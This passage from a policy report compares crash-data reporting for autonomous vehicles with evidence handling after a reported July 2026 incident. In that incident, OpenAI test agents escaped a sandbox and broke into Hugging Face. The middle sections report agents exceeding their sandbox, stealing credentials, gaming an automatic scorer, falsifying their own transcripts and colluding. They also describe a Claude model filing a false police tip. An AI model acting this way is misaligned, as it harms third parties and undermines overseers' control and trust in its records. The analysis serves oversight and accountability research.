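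In California, the DMV receives crash reports and can suspend permits, while the CPUC collects regular data on passenger services. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* expanded what companies must file. State law also requires a manufacturer to certify that its car stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in a read-only format, and to keep that data for three years. The federal rule on event data recorders requires neither sensor data nor three years of storage. But in the Cruise case, the car dragged a pedestrian after the collision, so a recorder that saved only the required 30 seconds would have missed the dragging.

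Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. This gives the state a record of the event that does not depend on the company detecting it.

Companies still compile the regular filings that California receives. China has something closer to a direct feed, with electric cars transmitting their position and dozens of other readings to government-backed monitoring centres. A manufacturer there cannot secretly change a speed reading that the authorities received before a crash. However, the state can also track every driver, including those who never crash. The equivalent for AI agents would be sending a regulator everyone's conversations. Sending only checkpoints would intrude far less, but the regulator would then have to request the contents after an incident.

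### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

The Standing General Order lets companies claim confidentiality for three items in the crash reports they send to NHTSA: the version of the automation system, whether the car was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative. In the narrative, the company must bracket the specific words it wants to hide. NHTSA receives the full report and publishes a redacted version.

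*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its crash reports to NHTSA, whereas GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota had redacted almost none. Lambert writes for Electrek, which is hostile to Tesla, but anyone can repeat the count from NHTSA's files. Lambert used the remaining fields, such as the city, the car and the time of the crash, to match some reports to fatal crashes in the local news. Outsiders can therefore sometimes identify the crash a report describes, but they cannot read Tesla's account of what happened.

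Tesla went further in its answers about the Cybercab, a driverless taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. American manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and in September 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified the Cybercab. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the agency sent 21 requests, which Tesla had to answer under oath. One concerned a standard that requires a foot control for the brakes. Tesla answered by the extended deadline of 30 October, but the public version of its response contains only one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

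NHTSA can still read Tesla's confidential answers, check them against the car and punish a false one. But because the answers are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether Tesla found a sound reading of the brake rule or simply declared that the rule did not apply. They also cannot tell whether NHTSA is asking hard enough questions about it.

The Dutch road authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving in April 2026 and then urged the rest of the European Union to accept it, but kept its safety evaluation secret. For *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*, Kirkham and Mannes (2026) obtained emails in which Tesla had pressed RDW since late 2024 to keep the safety review confidential. Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go* describes one from April 2025, in which Tesla asked RDW to confirm that it would "never"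 release a particular document. RDW says it decided on its own to withhold its evaluation, to protect Tesla's secrets. Regulators in six other countries, including Germany, Denmark and Norway, also refused to publish test data.

These files concern a system's approval, not a crash, but they show what public access can add. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) describes figures, revealed through public-records requests, that Tesla had shown to Swedish and Dutch officials. According to Carscoops, one comparison set Tesla crashes that triggered an airbag against all crashes by other vehicles, including milder ones. Suppose two groups of cars each have 100 crashes over the same distance, and airbags deploy in 20 crashes in each group. Counting only airbag crashes in the first group and all crashes in the second makes the first look five times safer,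 although the two have the same crash record.

RDW says it did its own extensive testing and did not rely on Tesla's statistics. That may be true, and RDW had far better access to the system than any journalist. But the public cannot check RDW's claim, just as RDW could not have checked Tesla's statistics without doing its own tests.

### Trade secrets

Manufacturers have a reasonable case for some confidentiality. One narrative reveals little, but Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 reports, by Lambert's count. If each gave the software version, the conditions and a full account of what the car did, a competitor could work out which releases had failed, where, and how quickly Tesla had fixed them, and so benefit from research Tesla had paid for. Companies that expect publication may also write shorter and more guarded narratives, leaving the regulator worse informed.

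But the same pattern of failures is what a buyer, a safety researcher or a cyclist would most want to know. Consumer Reports (2026) supported NHTSA's request to continue collecting the reports but objected to the redactions, because narratives help researchers and the public understand how a crash occurred. NHTSA reasons that most of the information on its form is already available from the police and public crash databases. A sentence saying that a car crossed a junction at 30 miles per hour and hit a cyclist reveals no engineering details, and the police will have recorded much the same information.

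The best evidence against blanket redaction is that GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota, which compete in the same market as Tesla, publish their crash narratives. They file far fewer reports, so they have less to lose, but it is hard to see why a competitor could exploit almost every Tesla narrative and almost none of theirs.

American law makes confidentiality claims fairly easy to bring. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a company need not show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Commercial information counts as confidential at least where the company keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. This is why NHTSA states in the Standing General Order that it makes no such promise for most of the form. For the three excepted items, NHTSA says that claims should be "narrowly tailored" and are not guaranteed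 to succeed. If it enforced that wording, Tesla could still bracket a reference to an unreleased feature but would have to publish the rest of the narrative.

The NTSB may publish even a trade secret if this is necessary to protect health and safety, after giving the company notice and normally a chance to comment. An official therefore has to weigh each secret against the danger. Under NHTSA's system, by contrast, the company first marks what it wants withheld, and the public sees the redacted version unless the agency finds time to object.

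## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test of frontier-model evidence

After AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the public learned what had happened mainly from the evidence Hugging Face could recover and the information OpenAI chose to release. By contrast, road regulators can order a manufacturer to hand over a crashed car's data.

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and an unreleased research model. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models escaped a test environment designed to isolate them from the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI says it intended none of this, but it was running its own models on its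 own software, and it held their transcripts on its servers.

### How two investigations became one

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and knew that the intruder had accessed several of its credentials. It did not know which model the agents ran on, or even whether that model was commercial or free for anyone to download. The cloud host in the retailer's case had the same difficulty.

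OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the developer's side. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but saw no connection with Hugging Face at the time.

The next day, OpenAI's responders examined files they had preserved from an account the agents had used for storage at a third company. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and it told OpenAI that its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks out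 this exchange as a favourite detail because OpenAI discovered its responsibility by trying to warn the victim.

The matching credentials alone were weak evidence, since two intruders can steal the same password. The server name pointed specifically to OpenAI, and the storage account appeared in both companies' records. Neither company had written the other's records, and OpenAI had good reason to hope they would not match. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

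### Three accounts of the same week

On 27 July, Hugging Face followed its first notice with a longer account, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. It covers about 17,600 actions, which the company reconstructed from the agents' logs on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. These logs are valuable because OpenAI did not control them, but Hugging Face's most detailed evidence still came from records produced by the intruding agents.

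OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

| Account | Main records | Period | Strongest on | Weakest on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
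| Hugging Face | Its own security data and the logs from the code sandbox | 9–13 July | What the agents did to its systems | Who ran the agents, and why they attacked |
| OpenAI | Transcripts, server data, security alerts and files from the third-party account | 20 April–29 July | Earlier warnings and its own response | What its managers knew |
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, all from OpenAI | Almost entirely 7–13 July | How the agents reasoned and worked together | Anything outside the agreed questions |

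The accounts agree closely on timing. OpenAI dates the agents' first success against a Hugging Face server to 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and Wijk and colleagues put it at around 04:40. Both rest on OpenAI's data, so their agreement proves little. Hugging Face's account is a better check. Hugging Face describes "roughly two and a half days" of intrusion and dates the last action it recovered to 14:14 on 13 July, 2.4 days after OpenAI's start time.

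The accounts from OpenAI and from Wijk and colleagues differ in some details. Both describe an agent finding exposed Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, but OpenAI counts 14 working credentials, while Wijk and colleagues count two. The agent may have confirmed two at first and the rest later, but neither account explains the difference.

They also differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. An AI system classified the transcripts of 100 agents, labeling 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or other agents' work as the main motive for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels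 carefully, and an agent could easily have wanted both.

Hugging Face could not have determined the motive for the theft from its own systems, because a stolen file looks the same whatever the thief wanted it for. Its staff could still judge how the agents behaved. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's timeline, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and his statement carries some weight because it comes from the victim.

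### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI, METR and Redwood agreed on the terms of the investigation on 29 July. The investigators would answer seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and how they reasoned. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

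OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because an agent first gained administrator access to an internal server that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. Those are sensible limits for a study of the attack, but they leave out May, when agents in training were already using the server to leave each other messages without permission, and the week after 13 July, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems.

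The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each set of data. They also could not run the research model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They took no fee, but to do the analysis they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

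OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the outline of its scope and terms. They negotiated how to describe the removals, and the investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

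The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. The paraphrasing matters more than it would with ordinary prose because the agents wrote in a clipped private shorthand. The investigators mark several paraphrases as uncertain, and readers cannot offer a better interpretation without seeing the original words.

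### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

On the first visit OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when the investigators asked for a broader set. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion, and nobody knew how much of the agents' activity they covered.

The investigators could measure how complete the transcripts were because the agents had left their messages in one main place on the internal server, and OpenAI had copied it. If the transcripts were complete, every message should appear in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. The investigators could therefore draw messages at random and search the transcripts for them, much as Zhao's auditor compared an agent's log with the mail gateway's.

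| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI selected them | Estimated share of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Searches for signs of the intrusion | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | As before | About 30% |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 more, some of them duplicates | A simple search for agents that had used the main message board | Just over 90% |

Of the 100 messages drawn on the second visit, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and only three of those could be traced to their authors. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages concerning the attack and traced a quarter of them. It estimated that the true share was roughly 30%, allowing for authors the search had missed.

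On the third visit, they traced 93 of 100 new messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more only to an agent. If the sample was random, the true share of messages traceable to an exact action is plausibly between 86% and 97%.

Part of the remaining gap came from automatic resets, which returned an agent's machine to an earlier state and dropped its recent history from the transcript. The investigators first calculated that resets had erased 7.5% of what the agents did after finding the message board. They then lowered the estimate to between 3% and 4%, but OpenAI removed their reasons, so readers cannot check the adjustment.

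The larger set of transcripts changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. If the inquiry had ended after two visits, its report would have been detailed and honest but would have left out one of the most important facts about the evidence.

On 3 August the investigators asked OpenAI for a much broader set of data, but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gap in public. OpenAI chose that option, saying that assembling the data would take substantial extra time. On 7 August the investigators submitted a draft saying they probably had less than half of the relevant activity. OpenAI then checked the figure, collected more transcripts and invited them back. The freedom to publish the gap seems to have given the investigators some leverage, though OpenAI may simply have needed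 the extra week.

The test is seriously limited because OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the messages. Comparing them would reveal careless selection, but not if OpenAI had deliberately trimmed both to match. Nothing suggests that it did. Hugging Face's records could have provided an outside check on the part of the activity that reached its systems.

### Relying on a suspect's own model

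Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack.

Wijk and colleagues report that one of their AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and that another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it described a plainly deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they write that they could not rule this out, particularly because the transcripts were full of examples of agents colluding.

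Hugging Face avoided this problem by accident. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own computers. OpenAI's filters also interfered with the METR team's work until OpenAI switched them off.

A future team could borrow Hugging Face's solution by running another developer's downloadable model on the company's own machines, giving it a random sample of the same transcripts and comparing the two sets of findings. The transcripts would stay on the company's machines, and the model under investigation would no longer be the only one analyzing them, though both models might still make the same mistakes.

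### When the agents corrupt the record

Wijk and colleagues found agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The cases they found were obvious tests, and the agents' written reasoning suggests they wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not human investigators. But subtler falsification would be harder to detect, so 7% is better treated as a minimum.

Most methods of protecting a log assume that any tampering will come from the log's keeper or a later intruder. In this incident, the system under investigation changed the record as it was being made, so a hash chain would still have verified, as in Dai and colleagues' tests. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had, but even a complete record disclosed in good faith can be false.

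OpenAI's report is hard to reconcile with this finding. It describes agents trying to tamper with their outputs and message logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". OpenAI may mean that no agent rewrote entries already in its main logs, and the investigators found no case of that either. Or its monitors may read a separate log that the agents could not reach. If that log exists, it is better evidence than the transcripts, and the investigators should have been given it.

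The copied messages have a similar weakness. OpenAI copied them on 20 July, a day after agents had again gained administrator access to the server that held them. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, because they saw little reason for agents to do so and found no successful attempt. However, they had no transcripts from those last days to check. Hourly checkpoints sent outside OpenAI would have shown whether the messages from the week of the attack had since changed.

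### What nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed

Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate "key findings", but does not say which ones. It hired CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, an arrangement that can let a company keep such work confidential in court.

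The most contested question is when OpenAI knew that its agents were out of control. OpenAI's report contains several admissions on this point. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents breaking the rules by accessing the internet. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked the internal server offline, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI paused its cybersecurity tests and resumed them on 7 July, the day before the agents got out again.

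OpenAI's explanation deserves less trust than these admissions. The company says the significance of the agents' messages was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. That may be true, but checking it would require staff emails, chat messages and incident tickets, which the outside investigators had no mandate to request.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Someone could check this claim by running the system on the saved transcripts, including some from harmless runs to see how often it raises false alarms. OpenAI has not published such a test.

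OpenAI also states in several places in its report that it found no evidence of some further effect. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs does not mean nothing left the system.

Critics of the outside inquiry object that METR and Redwood will get access to future incidents only if OpenAI allows it, and that OpenAI gained a reputation for openness without real scrutiny. Wijk and colleagues had conceded part of this in their report. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and they write that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and call the exercise a strong precedent.

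The critics are right that OpenAI held the power. It chose the dates, agreed to the questions, supplied the data and controlled the quotations. Even so, the investigators published the falsified transcripts, the weaknesses of their method and a list of everything they had not been allowed to study. Readers can use that list to judge how far the findings reach, although they cannot tell which sentences the investigators softened.

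### Rebuilding machines or preserving them

After a break-in, security staff want to wipe the affected machines in case the intruder left a way back in, but investigators want them untouched because disks and memory can hold traces that no log recorded. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines. OpenAI replaced the contents of its own with clean copies and began rebuilding the surrounding cluster, database and storage. Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's report mentions copying the disks first, though both companies may well have done so.

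Waiting to stop the agents would have been reckless, because on 19 July they were still gaining control of more of OpenAI's systems, and they obtained credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. An intruder with that much access can destroy evidence as well as steal data, so stopping it quickly also protects the evidence.

The usual compromise is to disconnect a machine and copy its disk and, if possible, its memory before wiping it. OpenAI did something similar with the storage account at the third company, where it set out to preserve the agents' files and remove them from public view. It found the Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files. If its staff had deleted the files without preserving them, OpenAI would have had no stolen credentials to report, and the two companies might have taken longer to realise they were investigating the same attack.

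OpenAI reports that it preserved the internal server's storage when it took the server offline on 5 July. But it told Wijk and colleagues that the replacement server, brought in the next day, started empty and that the switch erased all the agents' earlier messages. If the preserved storage still contains those messages, the investigators could have read them. Instead, they saw only one transcript from before 6 July and accepted OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. OpenAI's report quotes a message from 12 May, so at least some of the earlier material survived.

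OpenAI has also restricted access to the research model, which is sensible after the model broke into another company. It kept the weights, so an incident could still be replayed, but outsiders would now need supervised access to do this. OpenAI did not offer the METR team that access, and said that its own researchers could not use the model either.

### Demands from state officials, and a lawsuit

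On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, asking it to preserve all potentially relevant documents and data. They listed 11 categories, including the unreleased model, earlier incidents, and any concerns about the safety of its testing. They warned that failing to preserve this material could lead to spoliation penalties if the matter reached court.

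The letter is a demand, not a court order, but it makes it very hard for OpenAI to argue that it did not expect a legal dispute. It came two weeks after OpenAI began rebuilding its machines. A court would probably find that the duty to preserve evidence began before the letter, around 20 July, when OpenAI realised that its agents had broken into another company. The court would then have to decide whether wiping a compromised machine without copying it was a reasonable emergency measure.

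The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, two days before the METR team published its findings. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) demands much of what that team could not examine. It asks for all materials on how OpenAI discovered the intrusion, a description of OpenAI's safety measures, and the names of employees who had raised concerns about model testing. Most of the requests have no start or end date, so they cover the warnings in May.

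The subpoena also requires OpenAI to identify who destroyed any document that no longer exists, and when, how and why. If that covers the contents of the wiped machines, the answer would amount to a list of what was lost in the rebuild. OpenAI may black out legally privileged passages, but it must describe each one and give the basis for claiming privilege. The METR team, by contrast, had to negotiate over how to describe what OpenAI removed. However, Alabama's officials are investigating OpenAI for possible violations of consumer law, and the public may never see what they receive.

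A public interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group filed in a California state court and alleges that OpenAI knew that hundreds of agents were "running amok" (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

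No judge appears to have issued a preservation order in the case yet. The copyright litigation over ChatGPT went on for more than a year before a judge issued one. OpenAI has a general duty to keep relevant evidence in the meantime, but nobody outside the company can confirm that it is doing so. If the case survives, discovery could produce internal messages that show who knew what in May and June.

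### Disclosures by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic

Other organisations have reported agents misbehaving during tests. The Decoder reported in July that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and that it wanted developers to log them systematically and open the worst to deeper investigation.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has published an incident report on agents' unsanctioned behaviour during cybersecurity testing. Wijk and colleagues cite it as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. The institute does not sell the models it tests, so it has less reason than a developer to play down what they do. But if its test environment failed to contain them, it would have its own reputation to protect.

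Anthropic reported on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Like OpenAI, Anthropic searched its own records and judged for itself how serious its findings were.

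One of those cases is the reverse of the Hugging Face intrusion. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police had the tip and Anthropic had run the model, but Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident. Fortune reported in October that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

The police had an independent record of the tip, but someone had marked it as spam, and they had no particular reason to suspect an AI model had written it. Hugging Face noticed its intruder because the attack was large and set off alarms, and the attack left several clues that matched OpenAI's records. A single false message on a public form gives investigators much less to match. The police could have kept it for years without learning where it came from, unless Anthropic had gone looking.

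## Legal duties to keep and hand over records of frontier AI

OpenAI chose to publish its account of the Hugging Face intrusion and to let outside investigators in. A law can remove some of that choice by imposing any of four duties on a company: to create logs by building its system to record the system's activity, to retain those logs for a set time, to report incidents to an authority, usually in the company's own words, and to surrender the raw logs themselves.

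Any of these duties can fail without the others. A developer that must report incidents but need not keep logs can describe an incident truthfully and delete the transcripts a month later. If the law requires it to hand over logs but not to create them, it can truthfully reply that it has none.

| Rules | Create logs | Retain records | Report incidents | Surrender raw records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
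| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Logs, for at least six months | Within 2 to 15 days | To authorities, on a reasoned request |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | No | Incident documents for five years, under a voluntary code | "Without undue delay" | The Commission can demand information, with fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | No | Uncut versions of published documents, for five years | Within 15 days | No |

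### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The logging duty in the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes two groups of these: stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and systems built into regulated products. If an employer rents an AI agent that screens job applications, for example, Article 12 requires the agent's developer (the "provider" in the Act) to build it to record events automatically throughout its life.

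Under the text reproduced in Prighter's *Article 12*, the log must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the employer monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. For these systems, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

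The screening agent has no such list, and Zhao points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual log contents, such as inputs, outputs and tool calls, are not enough when people and AI share a task, because many failures come from confusion over who delegated what and who was checking. The employer's log might show the agent's low score and a recruiter's click on "reject", but not whether the recruiter had read the application.

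Technical standards could supply the missing detail, but the drafts also have gaps. Zhao examined an Internet Engineering Task Force draft on agent authorization, which sets seven minimum fields for an audit record. The fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient, so a log could satisfy the draft by showing that an agent emailed somebody's application without showing where it went.

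Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the employer. Under Article 21, a national authority can get access to the provider's logs by making a reasoned request. A rejected applicant has no such right under these articles, and if the applicant complains in the seventh month, both companies may already have lawfully deleted their logs.

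Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, but within 10 days after a death and 2 days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may file an incomplete first report and must then investigate (Taylor Wessing, 2025). It must also tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Under a similar rule for its servers, OpenAI would have had to tell the authorities before the rebuild, but not to copy the disks.

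Most of these duties were due to start for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delay also covers the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty presumably applies to no systems until then.

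The screening agent's harness might drop the tool calls it rejects, as SWE-agent did. If those calls were relevant, the provider may be breaking Article 12, but nobody could tell from the log. The provider and the employer must both keep logs, but their copies come from the same system, so comparing them would not expose the gap. Most providers of stand-alone systems also certify their own compliance, so a system can be sold without an outsider having tested its logging. An authority would need a record from another source, such as the employer's email server, to find the gap.

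### Why a test inside a developer falls outside these rules

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended use. Neither a general-purpose model in a hacking test nor the retailer's database agent has any of the listed uses. The same model could become part of a high-risk system if someone built it into a hiring tool, but Article 2(8) would still exempt research, testing and development before the system or model went on the market or into service. Article 12 would therefore not have required OpenAI to log its ExploitGym runs, even if the original dates had not changed.

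The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data about it. An unplanned escape fits that definition poorly, even one in which agents broke into a real company.

### Serious incidents involving general-purpose models

A separate chapter of the Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have the strictest duties. The Act presumes this status for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has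 published a reporting template and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Hugging Face intrusion caused no deaths, and the most likely grounds for calling it serious are harm to property and, if the agents reached personal data, a breach of data protection law.

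The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into dates. Providers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Its deadlines for a first report run from when the company learns of the incident:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
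- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

If the intrusion counted as a cybersecurity breach, OpenAI's five days to report it would have run from about 20 July, when it realised what its agents had done, to 25 July. The code also calls for updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports should describe the chain of events and, eventually, the root cause, including the outputs that led to the harm and the inputs behind them. Signatories keep this documentation for at least five years.

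An investigator would find those details far more useful than a bare notice. But neither the chapter nor the code requires a full transcript of every run, and the five-year rule covers only what a company has gathered about an incident it has recognised. If a developer deletes its transcripts after 30 days and notices a problem 40 days after a run, it can comply with the rule and still not have the transcript.

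OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published in September 2026, found that it had not filed reports on two other incidents. In one, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, according to independent security researchers, the agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack.

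A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems episode but had received no formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That inference is fair, and the narrow reading may also be legally correct. Outside researchers made the episode public, much as a newspaper alerted NHTSA to a fatal crash missing from Tesla's reports.

### What the Commission can demand

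Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model when that information is not enough or when it is investigating systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and require access through the model's ordinary interface or by other means, including source code. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

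The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the chapter's rules, refuses access for an evaluation, or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a request. The last ground would fit a selective summary like Cruise's crash report. But the Commission would still have to discover what the company left out, and these articles don't let its officials search a developer's servers.

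The penalty for incomplete answers also would not apply to every incomplete log. A developer whose harness had dropped some tool calls could hand over everything it held and so answer the request completely. An evaluation is more likely to expose the fault. If the AI Office obtained the harness as well as the model, its experts could run both with a second recorder attached, as Dai and colleagues did, and count the missing calls. They would learn that the harness loses entries but could not recover those lost during the incident.

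### The first requests

The reporting duty was already binding in July, but the Commission's power to fine began only on 2 August 2026, less than three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it learn of records that a company had not mentioned.

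Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission's questions to AI developers covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, the handling of outsiders' safety recommendations and the monitoring of models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to answer.

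By October the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Nobody has published the documents or the requests, so outsiders cannot tell what was missing. The move to formal requests matters because a company that answers one incompletely risks a fine.

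The Commission then asked for more information, according to a November report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An incident count is accurate only if it is complete, and each company has to search its own records to produce one. The Commission could check part of OpenAI's answer against Hugging Face's timeline and the RubyGems researchers' findings, but neither would reveal an incident that no outsider noticed.

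On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the proceedings could open that month or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission said it had sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies.

### The dispute over the research exemption

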